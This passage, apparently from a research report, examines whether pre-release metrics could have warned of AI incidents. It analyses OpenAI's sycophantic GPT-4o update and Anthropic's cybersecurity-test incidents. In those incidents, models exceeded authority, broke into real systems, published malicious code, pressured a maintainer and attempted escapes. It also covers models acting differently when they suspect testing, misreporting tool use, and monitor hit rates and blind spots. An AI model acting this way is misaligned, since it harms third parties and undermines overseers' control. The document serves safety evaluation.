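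Safety investigators could build a similar list of hazards, with the date when each one first became known in the industry. For cracked reactor nozzles like those at Davis-Besse, one relevant date is early 2001, when cracks were discovered at the Oconee plant. Other plants then had reason to inspect their nozzles more carefully, so a rise in reported leaks later that year might reflect closer inspection rather than faster cracking. An indicator based on such reports should count as an early warning only if it raised an alarm before the news from Oconee spread.

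## What reviews of AI incidents show about the metrics in use beforehand

AI safety has no dated reference set like the ones in drug safety, but AI companies sometimes publish post-incident reviews that explain what happened, why, and what earlier checks had shown. OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed reviews of incidents in 2025 and 2026. Both companies had been measuring their models beforehand, but the measurements gave little warning. The reviewers already knew the outcome, so hindsight bias may have affected their accounts of the earlier signs.

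### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an updated version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. It was noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April OpenAI had recognised the problem and changed the model's instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

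OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that staff made before the launch:

| Check | What it covered | Result before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update |
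| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide | Apparently passed |
| Expert testing | How the model felt to use | Some testers thought it slightly off |
| Sycophancy evaluation | | None in use |

The A/B test, which compares how users respond to two versions, was a particularly poor check for sycophancy. Among other changes, the update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test used the same kind of ratings. People often like being agreed with, so these ratings may well have improved as the model became more sycophantic, in which case lowering the threshold for a bad score would not have helped.

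The testers' comments were the closest thing to a warning before the launch, when OpenAI could still have prevented the incident by holding the update back. But their concerns were about the model's tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI now thinks the comments "were hinting at something important" and that launching was the wrong call.

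Whether the comments were a useful warning depends on how often testers say such things about harmless updates. If ten people test each update and each has a 10% chance of finding a harmless one slightly off, about 65% of harmless updates will draw at least one complaint. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so it could have looked up what testers said about the others. Its review doesn't report what they said, or how many testers had doubts about the April version.

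After the incident, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process. It also promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the A/B tests look good. Until then it had used evaluations of deception and false statements mainly to track progress, so a bad score would not necessarily have blocked a launch. OpenAI published no sycophancy scores for the April version or earlier ones, so outsiders can't tell whether the new evaluations would have flagged the April update.

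### Degraded responses from Claude

Three software bugs lowered the quality of some answers from Anthropic's Claude models in August and early September 2025. The review of the incident is useful because it gives numbers and dates, although the bugs did not obviously affect safety.

According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the first of three bugs appeared on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made this much worse on 29 August, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The other two bugs began on 25 and 26 August and caused errors such as Thai or Chinese characters in English answers.

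Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics did not detect the problems users reported. The company says its evaluations were not sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. It has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers, where a routing error would affect the score.

Even that might not have caught the first bug. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of a 1,000-question test correctly, but only 60% when requests are misrouted. The average score would fall by 0.16 percentage points with 0.8% of requests misrouted, and by 3.2 points with 16% misrouted. Chance typically moves such a score by about 1.3 points, so the test would probably have missed the bug for more than three weeks and might have caught it at the peak.

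An average over requests also understates how many people had trouble. If a user's request went to the wrong server, their follow-up messages were likely to go there too. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

A count of misrouted requests would have been a better indicator than any test of answer quality, and it would have been above zero for 24 days before the change on 29 August. The indicator is obvious only because the bug is now known, but Leveson's method could also have led to it, since Anthropic was assuming that each request reached a suitable server. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a similar criticism from a commenter, Mike Hearn, who noticed an apparent lack of ordinary software tests and objected to Anthropic's remedy of relying more on evaluations.

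User complaints were the main sign of trouble at the time. They spiked on 29 August, but nobody immediately linked them to the traffic change. The bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations. Anyone using complaints as an indicator would need to know how many arrive in an ordinary week.

Anthropic posted dated notices on its status page, so the record of what it knew at each stage is unusually good. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) shows that on 9 September the company had identified two bugs and believed both were fixed. On 12 September it added that one of them had also affected the Opus 3 model. The full review, published on 17 September, described three bugs. A reconstruction of what managers knew on 9 September should therefore use the first notice.

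The review also provides a rough control group. Customers could get the same model through Amazon, where misrouting peaked at 0.18% of requests, or through Google, where it peaked at under 0.0004%. If a proposed indicator rose just as much on those platforms, something other than the routing bug probably caused the rise.

Anthropic had a similar problem in the spring of 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces another round of complaints to three changes to the company's programming tool. Neither internal use nor evaluations reproduced the problems at first.

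One of the changes, in April, was an instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, staff ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop for two models. One drop in a broad set could be due to chance, although its appearance in both models makes that less likely.

In March, Anthropic made another change, reducing the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering. Its evaluations had already shown that this gave slightly worse results with much shorter delays, and the company judged that a good trade. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change about a month later. A more sensitive evaluation would not have helped, because the company had to decide how much quality to give up for speed, and it misjudged what users wanted.

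Anthropic also ran a small backtest of its automated code reviewer on the faulty code behind the remaining problem. The reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant code, but not when it used Opus 4.6. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that Anthropic could have caught the bug when it shipped on 26 March, because Opus 4.7 came out only on 16 April. Anthropic reports no results for harmless code changes, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

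### Four incidents in cybersecurity tests

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during three cybersecurity tests. It found a fourth case in August. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The cases involved Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and an unreleased research model.

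Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) revises that view and identifies two faults in the models themselves. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, in which a model keeps pursuing its task even though this could cause harm.

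Anthropic audits its models in simulated situations before release and publishes the results in documents called system cards. These audits did not reveal misalignment of this severity. None of them included a cybersecurity exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signals about whether it was real.

Milder signs had appeared earlier. In a business simulation, Claude Fable 5 rationalised taking part in price-fixing, which it had previously described as unethical. System cards had also reported reckless behaviour by Claude Mythos Preview. These cases fit the definition of a precursor, but an alarm triggered by any such case would have sounded very often. Anthropic later searched the training records of five recent models and found mild biased reasoning in roughly 2 to 4% of each model's training episodes.

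An outside evaluation of Mythos 5 would not have helped either, because it tested what the model could do, and such a test gives little information about whether a model will exceed its authority. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran Mythos 5 on 38 difficult software tasks before its release in June and found its capabilities roughly in line with the existing trend.

Another difficulty is that an audit can't warn of an incident if staff finish it afterwards, and these incidents happened in tests that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. An audit of the finished Opus 4.6 would also have examined a later version than the one in the incident. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this argument about another incident that summer, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models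 and data. That behaviour arose well before any final version existed, so testing the final version could not have caught it.

### Readings that Anthropic calculated afterwards

Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely. After the incidents, it built 12 scenarios designed to bring out such reasoning and ran each model through them five times. An AI grader scored the results from 1 to 10, with higher scores meaning worse reasoning. Anthropic also tested older models, which provided the kind of after-the-fact measurements a backtest needs.

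| Model | Median score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Five older models, from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.6 | 5 to 7 | Up to 5.9 |
| Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 5 | 4.5 to 4.7 |
| Mythos Preview | 1 | 2.4 |
| Mythos 5 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Opus 5 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 | 1.6 |

If Anthropic had had these scores before it released Mythos 5, it would have seen a clear deterioration from Mythos Preview but an improvement on the Opus models. A threshold of 4.5 would not have raised an alarm. Several older models scored worse than Mythos 5 without any known incident of this kind, so the score alone cannot separate the models that had incidents from those that did not. The older models were less capable and may have had fewer opportunities to cause an incident.

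The comparison may also be unfair to Mythos 5. Anthropic chose the scenarios after the incident, partly because they brought out biased reasoning in that model.

Anthropic made a second measurement from training records, estimating how often a model excused a reckless or dishonest act on the grounds that nothing was real. It looked at certain tasks that involved simulated websites and applications. Late in training, the rate was 0.14% for Mythos 5 and below 0.1% for Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. A threshold of 0.1% would have flagged Mythos 5, but also Opus 5, at 0.21%, even though Opus 5 had one of the best scores for biased reasoning in the table above.

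The most useful indicator might have been a check of the test environments' isolation from the internet, rather than a measure of the models' behaviour. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. Staff could have checked this safety assumption by trying to reach an outside address from each test environment before using it. The Opus 4.6 incident took place in January 2026, and Anthropic had the record of it for about seven months before anyone noticed. Since the other models are newer, a check that found the open connection in January could probably have prevented the later incidents.

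### Whether a small regression was a missed signal

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first had some training tasks meant to teach appropriate boundaries, for instance by rewarding it for accepting that a task was blocked. The second was trained without these tasks and was also penalised for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. It did slightly worse on alignment evaluations, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs, and the scores were generally comparable to Mythos Preview's. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

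In hindsight the regression looks like a warning. Anthropic now thinks leaving out the tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. But treating every drop of that size as a warning would have led to many false alarms.

Suppose the difference in score between two equally good versions varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point. An alarm for any drop of at least one point would go off in 16% of comparisons where nothing was wrong. With 20 independent evaluations, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 97%.

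The drop would also have been weak evidence of harm. If leaving out the tasks really lowers the score by one point on average, a one-point drop is only about 1.65 times as likely as it would be if leaving them out had no effect. A manager who thought there was a 50% chance of harm should then raise that to 62%.

A better argument that Anthropic missed something is that it knew exactly what it had changed, and had removed tasks meant to teach the model when to stop. Removing them was a plausible reason for the scores to fall, and a reason to test the model on impossible tasks before choosing a version. At the time, however, the company had little evidence that the removed tasks helped and some weak evidence that they made the model lazy.

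Later experiments gave more evidence for using the tasks. A version of Mythos 5 trained with more of them had an average biased-reasoning score of 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. But when Anthropic made the choice, it did not have the evaluation or the full set of tasks used to train this version, so the result doesn't show that the first version of Mythos 5 would have behaved much better. Anthropic says the two original versions behaved similarly, "just at slightly different rates".

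The regression was therefore a weak signal that looks stronger in hindsight. It crossed no fixed threshold, and choosing the first version might not have prevented the incident. As with GPT-4o, though, a clear preference among people who used the model outweighed a vague sign of trouble. Anthropic could learn more by finding every earlier pair of versions with a regression this large and checking how the chosen version behaved after release. Nobody outside the company can do this, because its review doesn't give the size of the regression.

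### What a review must contain

A review can support a backtest if it includes five kinds of information:

- Dated readings. The review should give the value of each metric before the incident and the date when someone could first have seen it.
- Thresholds in force. These are the values that would have blocked a launch or started an investigation at the time.
- The model version. Investigators need to know which version staff measured and which one was in the incident, along with its instructions, tools and safeguards.
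- The amount of use, such as the number of conversations or test runs.
- Comparable deployments without an incident, with the same metrics reported for them.

The three main reviews meet this standard only in part:

| | GPT-4o update | Response quality, 2025 | Cybersecurity tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated readings | Described in words, without scores | Share of requests affected, calculated afterwards | Mostly calculated afterwards |
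| Thresholds in force | None for sycophancy | None given | Normal variation between runs, used informally |
| Model version | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amount of use | No | Percentages without totals | Number of transcripts searched |
| Incident-free comparison | Other updates mentioned, without readings | Amazon's and Google's platforms | Other models |

Incident rates depend on which runs are counted. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. Six of those runs were part of an incident, or about one in 23,500. It later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents of similar severity. This larger search is less reassuring than its size suggests because it covered many kinds of task, and a run with no route to the internet is not a useful control, since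 this kind of incident could not have happened in it.

A separate incident shows how much test conditions matter. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that models had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations during its tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with internet access on and some safety filters off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs (21%).

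The other 34 runs are good controls because they came from the same evaluation. An investigator could check whether some reading taken early in a run differed between the nine and the 34. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, quotes AISI's technical paper as counting 19 instances in 122 attempts at two challenges. A single run can contain several instances, so 19 divided by 122 is not necessarily the share of attempts with an incident.

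Outside investigators can supply some of the missing information if companies let them. METR published a proposal for such investigations in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators should establish which models were involved, under what conditions and with what safeguards. They should also be able to run the models and search training data to see how often similar behaviour had occurred. This would identify the model version and provide some information about how much it was used. A backtest would also need the company's own metrics from the months before the incident, both for this model and for others that caused no trouble.

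METR's own investigation of the Hugging Face incident was much narrower. According to METR's account, reposted by beSpacific (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, looked mostly at the period from 7 to 13 July, and did not cover earlier incidents from training. This scope may be enough to understand what the models did, but not to reconstruct earlier metric readings.

METR also had limited access when it reviewed Anthropic's general safety argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims, partly on the basis of the company's alignment assessment, that its models are unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company does not know about. How well that assessment has worked in the past is therefore important evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) note in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked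 only from the company's internal version of the report. Reviewers who have only the report can criticise the argument but can't reconstruct what the audits showed for earlier models.

### Incident databases and reporting rules

Public databases of AI incidents are mainly useful for choosing the events, the first step of a backtest. The AI Incident Database collects cases from news stories and other public reports, and the OECD's monitor draws on news coverage. An entry usually describes what happened, when, and which companies were involved. Journalists rarely know what a company's internal metrics showed before an incident, so these databases can seldom supply readings or thresholds. They also leave out uneventful deployments, and the number of entries can rise because reporters have become more interested in AI.

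The OECD published a common framework for incident reports in 2025. It has 29 criteria, according to AI Investigations, an unsigned online guide for investigators. Consistent descriptions would make it easier to group similar events, but the reports would still leave out deployments that had no incidents.

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act covers serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The provider must normally report within 15 days of learning of a serious incident, and sooner after a death or a widespread disruption. It must also investigate the incident and take corrective action. AI Investigations notes that the article and its draft guidance specify what to report, to whom and by when, but not how to conduct the investigation.

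Two parts of the Act could help with a backtest. Before telling the authorities about an incident, a provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, which helps to preserve the version involved. Providers must also keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, which is long enough to examine the weeks before most incidents but too short to build up years of control periods. But the definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, such as injury, serious property damage or a violation of fundamental rights, so many near misses would go unreported.

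California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The reporting form must cover only four things:

- the date
- why the incident qualifies
- a short, plain description
- whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model

None of the four is a metric reading, a threshold or an amount of use. The definition is also narrow. It includes loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The GPT-4o update would probably not qualify. The four incidents in Anthropic's tests probably wouldn't either, because the company reports no injuries and found no attempt by the models to evade oversight.

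SB 53 may be more useful for what it requires before an incident. Large developers must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new advanced model. These summaries carry a date, are written without knowledge of any later incident, and cover both releases that go well and releases that go badly. System cards have the same advantages. But neither has to report the same metrics for every model, and a company that changes its evaluations between releases leaves no consistent series to test.

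The NRC could test its proposed indicators in 1999 because it had the same figures for plants on the watch list and for plants that were running well. To test AI indicators the same way, a regulator would need companies to report a few fixed metrics at regular intervals, whether or not anything had gone wrong, along with the model version and the amount of use.

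## Replaying AI incidents and forecasting the next deployment

AI incidents are easier to test after the fact than physical ones. Nobody can make the reactor head at Davis-Besse corrode again to find out whether a different alarm would have sounded, but the transcript of an AI incident records the instructions the model received, the actions it took and the results that came back. An investigator can replay the incident by running a new monitor over the transcript to see what the monitor would have flagged, by restarting the model partway through with one detail changed, or by letting another model take over.

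Repeating a replay many times helps investigators tell whether an outcome was typical or lucky. In one of the cybersecurity incidents of 2026, an unreleased research model broke into an outside organisation's system and stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. Anthropic restarted the model from that point and found that it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. Like an NRC grade, this rate estimates how close an event came to something worse, but it comes from counting outcomes rather than from a risk model.

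If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time. But if a model that carries on once tends to keep going, the chance of stopping by then could be much lower. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth.

### Running monitors on the transcripts

A monitor is a program, often itself an AI model, that reads another model's actions and flags or blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic ran several monitors on the transcripts of its first three incidents to see which would have caught them. The table shows the results for three of the monitors. Anthropic designed the offline monitor partly to catch unusually reckless actions like these, but it did not build the cyber classifiers or the auto-mode classifier for this kind of failure.

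| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers, which stop customers from using Claude for hacking | More than 40% of turns flagged | More than 40% | More than 40% |
| Auto-mode classifier, which checks a coding agent's actions before they run | 66% of actions blocked | 7% | 55% |
| Offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards | About 1% of actions flagged | Incident flagged | About 50% of actions flagged |

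The cyber classifiers' perfect hit rate means little. They raised an alarm on the instructions, before the model had done anything, because the instructions described a hacking exercise. They also flagged many actions the models took before reaching the internet. Anthropic does not use these classifiers in cybersecurity tests because they flag so much of the work.

The right control periods here are cybersecurity tests in which nothing went wrong. A classifier that flagged every one of these tests as well as every incident would have a likelihood ratio of 1. It could still be useful in ordinary customer traffic, where few conversations involve hacking, but showing that would require a separate test with controls from that traffic.

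Anthropic also tested new monitors that block attempts to escape from a test environment, and says they reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. But it built the monitors after the incidents, so this test is like checking a threshold against the accidents used to choose it. A test on incidents at other companies, in environments the designers had not studied, would be more convincing.

By Anthropic's count, the auto-mode classifier would have prevented two of the three incidents. The offline monitor would have caught two and probably missed the Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic considers the most serious. With only three cases, the 95% confidence interval for a hit rate of two thirds runs from about 9% to 99%.

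The score also depends on what counts as an alarm. The research model took more than 1,300 actions, so even a 7% block rate would have produced dozens of blocks. Those blocks might not have stopped the model, but they could have alerted someone watching. Anthropic doesn't report how many blocks an uneventful cybersecurity test produces, so it's unclear whether dozens would be unusual.

A transcript also can't show what would have happened after an alarm, because the model took the recorded actions without being interrupted. Anthropic ran a few replays in which the auto-mode classifier blocked an action and the model then continued. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. Anthropic expects that the classifier would eventually have stopped Mythos 5, but says it did too little testing to know how often the model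 would get through.

Lead time varied greatly between incidents. Mythos 5 settled on its plan to publish a malicious software package at around action 67 of 1,881 and published it at around action 1,400. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so if the actions were evenly spaced, an alarm at the first sign of the plan would have come at least seven hours before the package appeared. Opus 4.7 found the real company at action 1,816 and was downloading its users' email addresses 25 actions later, an estimated 7 to 25 minutes. A monitor that reads transcripts at the end of the day might have been too slow in both cases.

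### Rebuilding the incidents in simulation

Replaying a transcript shows what a model does in a situation that has already gone wrong. To see how often models get into such situations, Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents and ran each model from the beginning. In the main scenario, the model had to find a hidden piece of data but could get it only by going outside the permitted targets. Another AI model simulated the surrounding systems and people.

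Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These actions, all simulated, included faking an identity, planting malware and breaking into a third party's system. A second scenario tested whether models would try to leave an isolated test environment during ordinary programming tasks.

| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempted escape |
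|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The gap between Mythos 5 and its two successors in the main scenario is far too large to be due to chance. The absolute rates are less meaningful because the model running the simulation tries to provoke bad behaviour. A fixed environment would probably produce lower rates, and nobody knows how often real users create conditions like these.

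A harder problem is that the models took harmful actions only when they believed at least part of the situation was fake, and in these tests they were right. Some may have noticed that messages supposedly from people seemed to be written by an AI. Anthropic still worries about the behaviour, because a model that excuses harm in a simulation may mistake the real world for one. But the 31% and 33% figures could reflect flaws in the simulation as much as flaws in the models.

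The main scenario also fails a simple backtest. Opus 4.7 and an early version of Opus 4.6 were involved in real incidents, yet these models scored lower than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which have no known incident of this kind. Anthropic designed the scenario to reproduce the critical behaviour in the incidents, including the one at the UK institute. The worst of that behaviour came from Mythos 5, so it is not surprising that Mythos 5 stands out. In the escape scenario, Anthropic again describes Mythos 5 as the worst model, but its chart shows Sonnet 4.6 scoring higher.

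Anthropic's third scenario copied parts of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. None of the eight released Claude models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat on tasks did so in 38% of runs. Without that second result, the first might only show that the test was too hard or too artificial to produce the behaviour. The scenario can therefore detect at least one kind of badly trained model, which most safety tests have not been shown to do.

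### The UK institute's replay

In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a replay of its own incident, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The paper describes the most severe case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure a maintainer into accepting it.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) returned to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. During long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another AI model simulating the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer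 and the limits of the task.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But even with all 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced the attacks to three of 25 runs (12%, 95% confidence interval about 3% to 31%).

A company could easily ask a model what it would be wrong to do and track the share of good answers as a safety indicator. In this replay, that indicator would have improved steadily as the edits accumulated, while the behaviour it was supposed to represent did not change.

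Six of the seven models in this part of the study, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm real people. The finding depends somewhat on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behaviour was clear in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

The replay doesn't estimate how often this behavior would occur in a fresh test, because it starts when the attack is already prepared. AISI found unsanctioned actions in one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 original runs, compared with nine of 43 for Mythos 5. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol also frequently attacked when it took over from Mythos 5's summary. A model can therefore be unlikely to prepare an attack on its own but still likely to carry out one that another model has prepared.

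To check whether the behaviour was specific to this incident, Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios and found that other models carried out similar attacks. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model describes its situation as a simulation. That seems right, given that Mythos 5 described real people as simulated.

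Good behaviour is weaker evidence of safety when a model suspects it is being tested. The seventh model, Opus 5.5, never attacked in the replay, but the researchers think this may be partly because it more often reasoned that someone might be testing its alignment. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay results because it recognised the simulation too often. If models keep recognising tests, replays will become less informative about the newest models, which most need testing.

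### Simulating a deployment

OpenAI's deployment simulation, the method for which Williams and colleagues built their graders, replays ordinary conversations instead of incidents. Its purpose is to forecast how often a new model will misbehave once the public is using it. It has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of messages that users sent to the current model. For each one, keep the conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
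2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. Fix the list of behaviours and the grader for each, then measure how often each behaviour occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecasts.

This approach largely keeps models from noticing that they are being tested. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with almost 100% of examples in traditional evaluations.

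Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 the test was retrospective, so the researchers could already have known how the models behaved. For GPT-5.4 they publicly registered their forecasts on 6 March, before release. They then made the simulation more realistic after release and registered new forecasts on 20 April, still one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

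### How good the forecasts were

For a launch decision, it helps to know whether a behaviour will become more or less common. The researchers compared the simulation with "challenging prompts", a set of past conversations that had made models misbehave, which OpenAI already used to evaluate new models. The comparison covers nine kinds of disallowed content, such as hate and extremism. When a behaviour's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the two methods predicted the direction correctly this often:

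| Release | Simulation | Challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 (retrospective) | 8 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| GPT-5.4 (outcome-blinded) | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Total | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |

The total is encouraging, but most of the cases are retrospective, and random guessing would get all four of the blinded cases right one time in 16. The simulation's lead comes from five cases that it got right and the challenging prompts got wrong. Three of those involve extremist content, for which the challenging prompts produced no unsafe replies from any model and so could not predict a change in either direction. For smaller changes, the simulation got eight out of 14 right and the prompts got nine.

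The researchers also tested the forecasts against the simplest alternative, assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, so the test gives no evidence that the simulation forecasts better than assuming no change.

That result changed during the study. The p-value was 0.20 with the forecasts of 20 April. The researchers then found that they had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7, an error that made the simulation look better. They also corrected a mistake that had weakened the challenging prompts. The simulation still did better than the prompts on rates, with a p-value of 0.047. The researchers do not treat this as confirmation, because they made the corrections after the outcomes were known.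 They deserve credit for publishing every stage, since both corrections made their method look worse.

Across all three releases, the forecasts and the real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes no change.

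Williams and colleagues report that the simulation beat the no-change assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But nobody knows before release which categories will change that much, and the no-change assumption is bound to do badly on categories selected because they changed. A manager would want to know how often a forecast of a large change comes true. In the published figures, the forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories. The real rate moved in the predicted direction in five of those eight.

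The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation did best in the first row, where it predicted almost exactly that the rate of false statements about tools would more than triple. The forecast in the last row was 21 times too low. If OpenAI had set a threshold of 20 cases per 100,000 for that behaviour, the simulation would have raised no alarm, although the real rate was well above the threshold.

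To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. Any difference from its real rates had to come from the simulation rather than from changes in what users asked. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation, and without them the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since fixed what it suspects was the main fault, but only forecasts for later models can show whether the fix worked.

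### Calculator hacking as a test of sensitivity

In calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. OpenAI knows of no other significant new kind of misbehaviour in the ChatGPT conversations it studied, and the researchers report that their automated search of simulated replies would have found this one before release.

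This is equivalent to a backtest with one accident and one hit, so the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate runs from about 3% to 100%. The behaviour was also fairly common, which makes it much easier to find than a rare one. The researchers already knew about it when they ran the search, so they could recognise a vague description of it in the output as a success.

Other new kinds of misbehaviour may also have gone unnoticed. The researchers looked for them in GPT-5.4's real conversations and found none, but their statistical test assumes that the search would catch anything appearing at least ten times in the sample. If the search can't detect some kind of misbehaviour, it will miss it both before and after release, and the forecast will look correct. The researchers could test that assumption by planting examples of unfamiliar misbehaviour and counting how many the search finds.

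Williams and colleagues call the result "limited positive evidence about sensitivity". This evidence applies only to noticing that a behaviour exists. Their forecast of how common calculator hacking would be in GPT-5.4 was wrong by a factor of 21, though they had a grader for it by then.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The test also covered only single replies in ChatGPT, so it could not have warned of incidents in which a model took more than a thousand actions during a hacking exercise.

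OpenAI has begun to extend the method to longer tasks. It used about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions with GPT-5.4 to forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.5, with another model simulating the result of each command. At first, a model asked to pick the real session out of a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. Giving the simulator access to the original code and past results raised this to 49.5%, about what guessing would give. That is good evidence that the simulation is realistic, but the paper does not compare the forecasts with GPT-5.5's actual behaviour.

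### A version that outsiders can run

Only OpenAI has its users' private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users of older ChatGPT versions agreed to share. They had five OpenAI models write new replies in about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the rates of misbehaviour in those replies with the real rates.

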